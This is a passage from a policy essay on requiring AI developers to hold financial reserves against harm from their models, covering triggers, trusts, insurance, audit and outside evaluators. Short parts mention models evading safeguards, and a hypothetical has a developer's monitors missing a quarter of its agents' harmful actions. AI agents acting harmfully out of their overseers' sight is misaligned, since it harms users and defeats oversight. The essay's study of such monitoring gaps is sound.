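The buffer would have to grow with the business. Suppose customers double their use of the models every year and the cost of mass litigation doubles too. After four years, the same rise in probability adds $9.6 billion instead of $600 million. Even if the developer had doubled its contributions each year, from $150 million to $1.2 billion, it would have saved only $2.25 billion, less than a quarter of the increase. Spain's banks grew more slowly, and their formula raised their contributions when they lent more.

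Spain used its fund to offset losses in the banks' reported profits. An AI developer would do better to keep its buffer out of reported profits, recording the full $1.1 billion in its accounts and holding the buffer as cash in a trust. Reported profits would still swing, which would warn investors, but the developer would not have to raise $600 million in a bad quarter. Someone other than its managers should decide when it may draw on the money, because managers will be tempted to treat every disappointing year as an emergency.

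### What should trigger a larger reserve

Banks reserve for one year of expected losses on a loan, then for lifetime expected losses if its risk rises significantly. If the developer expects customers to use its models for three more years, with small claims of $100 million a year, the same rule would raise that part of the reserve from $100 million to $300 million. The extra $200 million would give developers an incentive to avoid whatever triggered the increase.

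Some developers already have tests that could serve as triggers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic add safeguards when a model may have crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. As a precaution, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that more testing would show the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI treated two of its products as "high capability" without definitive evidence. If these decisions had also reduced each company's reported profit by $200 million, both would have had a reason to wait for the evidence. The thresholds also measure how capable a model is, not how widely it is used, so a very capable model that few people can use may produce few claims.

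Incident reports could also serve as the trigger. California requires leading developers to report critical safety incidents and penalizes those that don't, but *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that this duty creates no new liability for the harm itself. Using these reports as the trigger would penalize developers for reporting honestly. A developer that kept quiet could save far more in reported profit than the maximum penalty of $1 million.

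The number of claims is harder to manipulate, since other people make them. The developer expects 10,000 a quarter. A rule could presume that the risk has risen significantly once there are more than 15,000, unless the developer can show another cause, such as a law firm's advertising campaign. A similar presumption applies to loans once a payment is 30 days late, and both take effect only after the trouble has started. Claim counts are useless for anticipating a catastrophe, which produces no claims until it happens. No trigger is necessary for models whose weights the developer has published. The developer can't recall them, so it should reserve for harm over their whole expected life from the first day.

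### Where the money sits and what insurance takes off

If the developer merely records the $500 million, it can still spend the cash. Putting the money in a trust would cost the developer the difference between what safe assets earn and what it could earn elsewhere. If safe assets earn 4% and the developer could earn 10% elsewhere, the cost is 6% × $500 million = $30 million a year.

For small claims and lawsuits, $30 million seems a reasonable price for protecting victims if the company fails. The case is much weaker for the $100 million that covers catastrophes, because it would pay for only 0.02% of the damage. The trust would also need separate compartments. If everyone could claim on the same $500 million after a catastrophe, the catastrophe's victims would use up the money meant for people with small claims and still receive about 0.1% of what they had lost.

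Insurance reduces the reserve by the amount the developer expects to recover, which it can work out from the policy's terms as Xu and colleagues do. Suppose the developer buys a policy that covers 80% of a $300 million layer of litigation losses, starting at $500 million. If the lawsuits cost $3 billion, they exhaust the layer and the insurer pays $240 million:

- Expected recovery: 10% × $240 million = $24 million
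- Reserve after insurance: $500 million − $24 million = $476 million
- Charge when the chance rises to 30%: 20% × ($3 billion − $240 million) = $552 million

A policy close to the largest that insurers now offer for AI would therefore barely reduce either the reserve or the jump. The premium would also exceed $24 million, since the insurer has to cover its costs and wants a profit. The policy would provide the developer with $240 million in a bad year, but it would not lower the developer's average annual cost.

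It also has to be sure that the policy applies. Trout reported in 2025 that brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, and that courts tend to favour the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. That is some comfort to a company already being sued, but a policy that pays only after the insurer loses in court is a poor reason to reserve less. A cautious rule would let developers deduct only cover that expressly includes AI and require them to show the full liability and the expected recovery on separate lines.

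### What an auditor could rely on

An auditor could check the $100 million for small claims against claim files, payment records and the previous year's forecast. For the lawsuits, it could question the developer's lawyers and look at settlements elsewhere. But accountants have no way to judge whether a model might evade its safeguards. They would have to rely on technical specialists with access to the developer's systems. Two developers began giving some specialists that access in the autumn of 2026.

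Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

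Anthropic soon used that right. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions.

Redactions would matter less to an auditor than to the public. Auditors publish an opinion but keep their working papers confidential. METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it from the report, and an accounting firm could rely on METR's work if Anthropic let the firm read the same material.

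The limits on what the specialists may examine are more serious. Four organizations will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. One of them, the research lab Transluce, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff get six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access they request. They may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

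Another assessor, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

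Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms, which let Apollo disclose any refusal. Auditors get similar written confirmations from managers but don't accept them as sufficient evidence on their own. An auditor whose client chose which records it could see would have to qualify its opinion or refuse to give one. For an auditor, the most useful part of Transluce's terms may be its promise to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, because this would show which evidence was missing.

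Independence is also a problem. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR would probably still fail the independence test for accountants, citing METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. This objection seems stronger, because a law could prevent this, but none does. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both developers sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

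These evaluators do challenge the companies, however. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample. A bank's auditor does something similar when it questions the evidence for an overlay.

The assessments could help most by showing whether a developer's records are complete. OpenAI has asked METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest training run of a certain type, including failures that the company's own monitors missed. Suppose a similar check on the imaginary developer's deployed agents found 80 harmful actions, and its monitors had caught only 60 of them, missing a quarter. If the developer had based its $100 million forecast of small claims on the monitors' count, the forecast should be a third higher, about $133 million.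 None of the assessments attempts to estimate the yearly chance of a $500 billion accident, so an auditor could confirm how the developer arrived at 0.1% but not whether that figure was right.

### What the developer, investors and victims would gain

A reserve puts a price on risk in the year when managers take it. If the imaginary developer's models carry out 10 billion tasks a year, the reserve comes to five cents a task, which the developer can add to its prices. It also changes which safeguards look worth buying. Suppose two are on offer at $100 million each:

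| Safeguard | Fall in expected harm ($ million) | Fall in the reserve ($ million) | Does the developer gain by buying it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of mass litigation | 150 | 150 | Yes |
| Halves the chance of catastrophe | 250 | 50 | No |

The second safeguard does more good, but mostly for people the developer could never have compensated. The price signal works only for harm the developer would pay for. A rule that made developers ignore the limit of their own assets when calculating the reserve would correct this, since the second safeguard would then reduce the reserve by $250 million.

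Investors would gain a figure that the company could not word differently for different readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The version METR read gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The private version was more useful, though neither was false. If a developer had to publish its reserve with the probabilities behind it, an auditor could compare those probabilities with what managers told the board.

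Victims gain only if the developer funds the reserve, and in this case they gain little, because a company with $100 billion can pay small claims and a $3 billion judgment without a trust. The trust would be valuable if the company later failed or if a smaller company had caused the harm.

### Objections and replies

Lawyers for the injured would read the reserve closely. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the law expects a prudent developer to act on what its own systems reveal, and treats logs and risk assessments as evidence of what the developer knew. Plaintiffs who can obtain those documents don't need the reserve to show that the developer foresaw the harm, so it would add little to their case on that point. The amount is more sensitive, because it could reveal what the developer expects to pay in a particular case. The developer can hide one case in a total of $500 million, but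 if the total rises by $600 million in the quarter after the hospital incident, the lawyers will know that the incident caused the increase. Barring the figure from court would not help, because most cases settle and the lawyers could still use it in negotiations. The developer could instead give the details to a supervisor at once and publish them a year later, but investors would then lose the early warning.

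The danger of profit smoothing comes almost entirely from reserves for catastrophes. Managers could hide $900 million of profit in a good year by raising the estimated chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, then release the money in a bad year by lowering the estimate again. No auditor could prove either estimate wrong. Managers have less room with small claims, because a bad forecast will show up in next year's payments. Lawmakers could have a supervisor set the estimate for every developer, or keep catastrophes out of reported profit altogether.

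Smaller developers would carry a heavier load. Take a start-up with $1 billion of assets, a tenth of the customers and an equally dangerous model:

- Small claims: 4,000 × $10,000 × 25% = $10 million
- Mass litigation: 10% × $300 million = $30 million
- Catastrophe: 0.1% × $1 billion = $1 million

The start-up's reserve of $41 million is 4.1% of its assets, about eight times the large developer's share. One response is to exempt small companies or give them more time, as FASB did with CECL. But the start-up's expected harm is $540 million, more than half the large developer's, and it could pay for almost none of a catastrophe. Exempting small companies from funding the reserve is easier to defend than exempting them from estimating the harm, and any rule for catastrophes should depend on how dangerous the model is, not on the company's size.

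The last objection is that current accounting rules do not let the developer record the reserve, because it owes nothing yet. It could still put $500 million in a trust and explain the estimate in its annual report, though its profit would not fall until the harm occurred.

Lawmakers could take a more direct route and create the obligation themselves. If a statute required every developer to pay a fixed sum into a compensation fund on the day it released a model, the developer would owe the money from that day, and ordinary accounting would record the charge before the harm occurred, without any expected-loss rule. But because the legislature would set the amount, the charge would not show what harm the developer itself expected from its models.
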